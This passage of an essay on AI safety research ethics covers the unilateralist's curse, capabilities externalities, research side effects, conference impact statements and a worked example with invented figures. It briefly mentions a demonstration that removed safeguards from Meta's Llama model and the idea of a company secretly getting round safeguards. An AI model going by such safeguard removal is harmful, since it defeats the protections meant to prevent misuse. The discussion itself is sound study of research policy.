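A common rule can work where one researcher's refusal would not. In the earlier example of ten teams, one team's refusal would have changed nothing, but refusal by all ten would have delayed X by three years. However, rules are slow to negotiate and can stop useful work. Negotiating may also spread the knowledge that people want to contain. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that joint testing of whether AI can help make weapons could leak sensitive information to a rival. It therefore compares the risks of cooperation across four areas of safety research.

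### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five researchers have each found the same result, and publishing it would do harm. Each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that all five keep quiet is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the probability that at least one publishes is 67%. With *N* researchers who each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the formula is:

```
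probability that somebody publishes = 1 - (1 - p)^N
```

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It can occur without selfishness or bias. All five researchers want what is best for everyone, and their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, but the most optimistic one decides for all of them. With ten researchers, the probability rises to 89%.

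The curse limits what private restraint can do. If one of the five decides to keep quiet whatever happens, there is still a 59% chance that one of the other four will publish. A majority vote works far better, because at least three of the five would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 6%. This assumes their errors are independent. If all five rely on the same faulty paper, a vote will not correct the mistake.

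Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. The obvious way to do this is to talk and share evidence. If talking would reveal the secret, each researcher can suppose that everybody else has decided against publishing and ask whether publishing still looks wise. In one version of their model, with four people, each should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. People can also leave the decision to an institution, or imagine how a vote would go. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the curse, because height is unrelated to optimism.

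The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that fission could produce a chain reaction, and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom et al. set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. In 1974, by contrast, American microbiologists agreed together to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

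One objection is that many good things began with someone who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a fair vote might include the public. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more generally. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that, among people who can act alone, the curse affects only those who ignore their own fallibility.

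The case for conformity is stronger for dangerous research than for leaks about a war, because a researcher who wrongly keeps quiet can usually publish later. But the same arithmetic is an argument against rules that need everyone's consent. If five companies must all accept a useful safeguard and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 67% chance that at least one will block it.

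### Checks a researcher can run

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose that safety researchers measure how much a method improves a safety goal, such as noticing unfamiliar inputs, and how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy at recognising images. They call an unintended gain in capabilities a "capabilities externality". More accurate image models also tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar inputs, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by training a more accurate model, which would make it no safer than ordinary progress would have. Some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer those.

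They also provide a form with 15 questions, one of which asks authors to name a way their own work could hasten capabilities or catastrophe. They filled it in for a well-known way of training image models to resist deliberately misleading inputs. They answered that this method makes models less accurate on ordinary images, but that related research had improved language models.

Measuring is worthwhile because guesses are unreliable. Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, found it difficult to predict which safety tests correlate with general capability. Scores on two popular tests of whether a model gives answers people prefer had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with general capability, compared with an average correlation of about 0.68 between ordinary capability tests. They recommend reporting the correlation with general capability for every new safety test.

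For work on a dependency path, though, the check can give the wrong answer. The reliability method would pass easily because it doesn't make an agent more capable. The form also counts a conflict with commercial usefulness as a weakness, because companies under pressure won't adopt a method that has one. A method that companies are eager to adopt therefore looks better, even though their eagerness brings the release forward. Hendrycks and Mazeika tell the field to guard against safety work that leads to earlier release by giving people a false sense of security, but release can also come earlier when the added safety is real.

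Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, come closer to asking about dependencies. They describe 29 research directions and list possible side effects of each. For example, tools that explain an AI system's decisions might let engineers build much more complex systems. If the tools then failed on systems nearly powerful enough to be unstoppable, people would have reached those systems sooner and without a way to check them. Critch and Krueger have the same worry about making a system's stated confidence match its success rate, which is part of the reliability researcher's work.

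Critch and Krueger also give a reason for secrecy unrelated to misuse. If researchers publish every safety test, developers will fix whatever the tests detect and may miss everything else. When the stakes are very high, Critch and Krueger want some tests kept from the developers until the final decision about release. They present the side effects as possibilities rather than forecasts, and say that excluding every research direction that had any would have left almost nothing to recommend. Their lists help a judge find missing arrows on a dependency graph, but the judge still has to supply the dates and probabilities.

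Critch went further in 2024 and argued that the safety of any technical field depends on who uses its results. An obedient AI can help its user build a dangerous one, and so can a truthful AI that answers the user's questions. Critch thinks that advances in alignment almost always make powerful AI arrive sooner, because companies put them into products and their own programming tools almost immediately. Critch doesn't conclude that alignment research is bad, since earlier arrival is sometimes safer. Critch advises researchers to work out who will receive a result and what they will do with it, and doesn't offer a simpler test.

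Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe a case that fits this argument. China's internet regulator reportedly requires AI companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse to answer. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The techniques that stop a model from answering questions about building a bomb also stop it from answering political ones. They still want alignment research to continue, because they think unaligned systems would do serious harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) likewise holds that safety depends on users and circumstances as well as on the system.

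One reader of Critch's argument objected that if the largest danger is AI that nobody can direct, work on making AI obedient helps on average, even if nobody can say who will use it. That is a fair reply for someone choosing a career, but less convincing for someone deciding whether to publish a particular method, because the likely users are often known by then. Another reader suggested that frightening demonstrations, such as one that removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama model, are nearly always good. A third pointed out that this depends on publication, because if only a disreputable company had the technique, it could secretly get round the safeguards.

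Researchers have adopted these checks unevenly. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* announced $50,000 in prizes for papers that adequately explained how they related to existential risk from AI. It is unclear how many researchers have used the 15-question form since then. Critch's advice is hard to adopt formally because it isn't a procedure. The large conferences have their own, weaker requirements. NeurIPS requires a checklist but not a section on wider effects. Under the checklist's guidelines, which *ThinkSafe* (2026) reproduces, authors should point out any "direct path" to negative applications. The reliability researcher could truthfully report none, because several other people's decisions come between the method and a catastrophe.

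ICML, another leading conference, lets authors use a standard sentence when the effects of their work are well established. Ball and Hackemann cite a study of the statements that NeurIPS required in 2020. It found that most authors wrote superficially and focused on the benefits. In later interviews, computer scientists agreed that they should think about unintended consequences but rarely did, partly because their field rewards speed.

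### Errors of judgement

Those statements suggest how easily people reason towards the work they already like. The more each estimate depends on guesswork, the easier it is to nudge all of them in the same direction. A researcher might assume a little more slack, slightly more competition and a slightly safer product, and together these can make a harmful project look harmless. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a version of this in teams that believe their motives are the purest and conclude that they must build powerful AI first. It helps to write down beforehand what evidence would justify stopping the project, and to ask someone with nothing to gain from it to make the estimates separately. Researchers can also ask whether they would accept the same argument from a company they distrust.

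Researchers can bear some responsibility even if their work brings powerful AI forward by almost no time, though some people think otherwise. In the discussion of Soares's model, one commenter thought that a bright doctoral student who avoided capabilities research would change the date of powerful AI by "about zero" and would learn much less. Another replied that nearly everyone's expected effect on anything important is tiny, including their effect on solving alignment. Students who ignore a small harm should also ignore an equally small benefit, which leaves them no reason to do safety research. The first commenter's point about learning still holds, because a student can learn from an experiment without publishing it.

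The opposite error is to treat involvement as guilt. Almost every job in AI is on some path to a dangerous system, so a person who feels guilty about all of them has no way to prefer the less harmful ones. The people most likely to feel this way are also the ones whose loss would hurt the field most.

### One project from start to finish

A university group is developing a method that lets an AI agent predict, before it starts a task, whether it will fail. The group expects to finish in month 12. The numbers that follow are invented.

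The end point is the day a company first lets an agent powerful enough to cause a catastrophe act without supervision. The company will have a trained model in month 18 and needs six more months to turn it into a product. There is a 60% chance that it will wait until it can predict failures before starting on the product, and a 40% chance that it will go ahead regardless.

With the group's method, the release comes in month 24 in either case. Without it, the date depends on other people and on whether the company waits:

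| When the company gets a method without the group | Probability | Release if the company waits | Advance due to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| By month 18 | 50% | Month 24 | 0 |
| Month 24 | 30% | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Month 27 (a cruder substitute) | 20% | Month 33 | 9 months |

If the company waits, the average advance is 3.6 months. It has a 60% chance of waiting, so the overall average is about 2.2 months, or 0.18 years. Suppose a year of preparation would remove 0.6 percentage points of step risk and add 0.1 points of state risk. Each year of advance then adds 0.5 points of total risk, so the group's method adds 0.09 points.

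The method also prevents accidents, but only if the company goes ahead regardless and nobody else has a method in time. There is a 20% chance of this. In that case, the group's method lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 points, so its expected benefit is 0.04 points. Publishing in month 12 therefore raises the risk by 0.05 points on balance, with all of the harm coming from the cases in which the company waits.

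The group can foresee all this, because everyone in the field knows that companies want such a method. If the group published at once, it would bear some responsibility for the added risk, though less than the company and less than if it had helped plan the launch.

Abandoning the project would avoid the harm but also lose the benefit. The group could instead finish the method, keep it private, and publish immediately if the company starts building its product without a way to predict failures. This would keep the 0.04-point benefit. A 25% chance of an early leak would add about 0.02 points to the risk on average.

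| Choice | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Publish in month 12 | +0.05 points |
| Abandon the project | 0 |
| Help a regulator plan emergency shutdowns instead | −0.01 points |
| Finish the method and hold it back | −0.02 points |

The shutdown plans help little here because the group has no experience of such work, but a common rule could help much more. If every group working on the problem held its method back on the same terms, a company that waited would have to use the cruder substitute and release its agent in month 33, which would lower the risk by about 0.18 points. The agreement would last only about a third of the time if five groups each had a 20% chance of breaking it, but proposing it would do little harm if the group describes only the kind of result it expects.

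So the group decides to finish the method, hold it back and approach the others. While the method is secret, nobody outside can check it, and hospitals that use weaker agents must do without it. Whether secrecy is still worthwhile depends mostly on the 60% chance that the company would wait. If that chance were below 40%, even immediate publication would lower the risk, although holding back would still lower it slightly more. The group should therefore find out how the company has treated its own reliability standards in the past. If the chance that it would wait turns out to be only 10%, secrecy would lower the risk by about 0.01 points more than publishing, and the group should probably publish.
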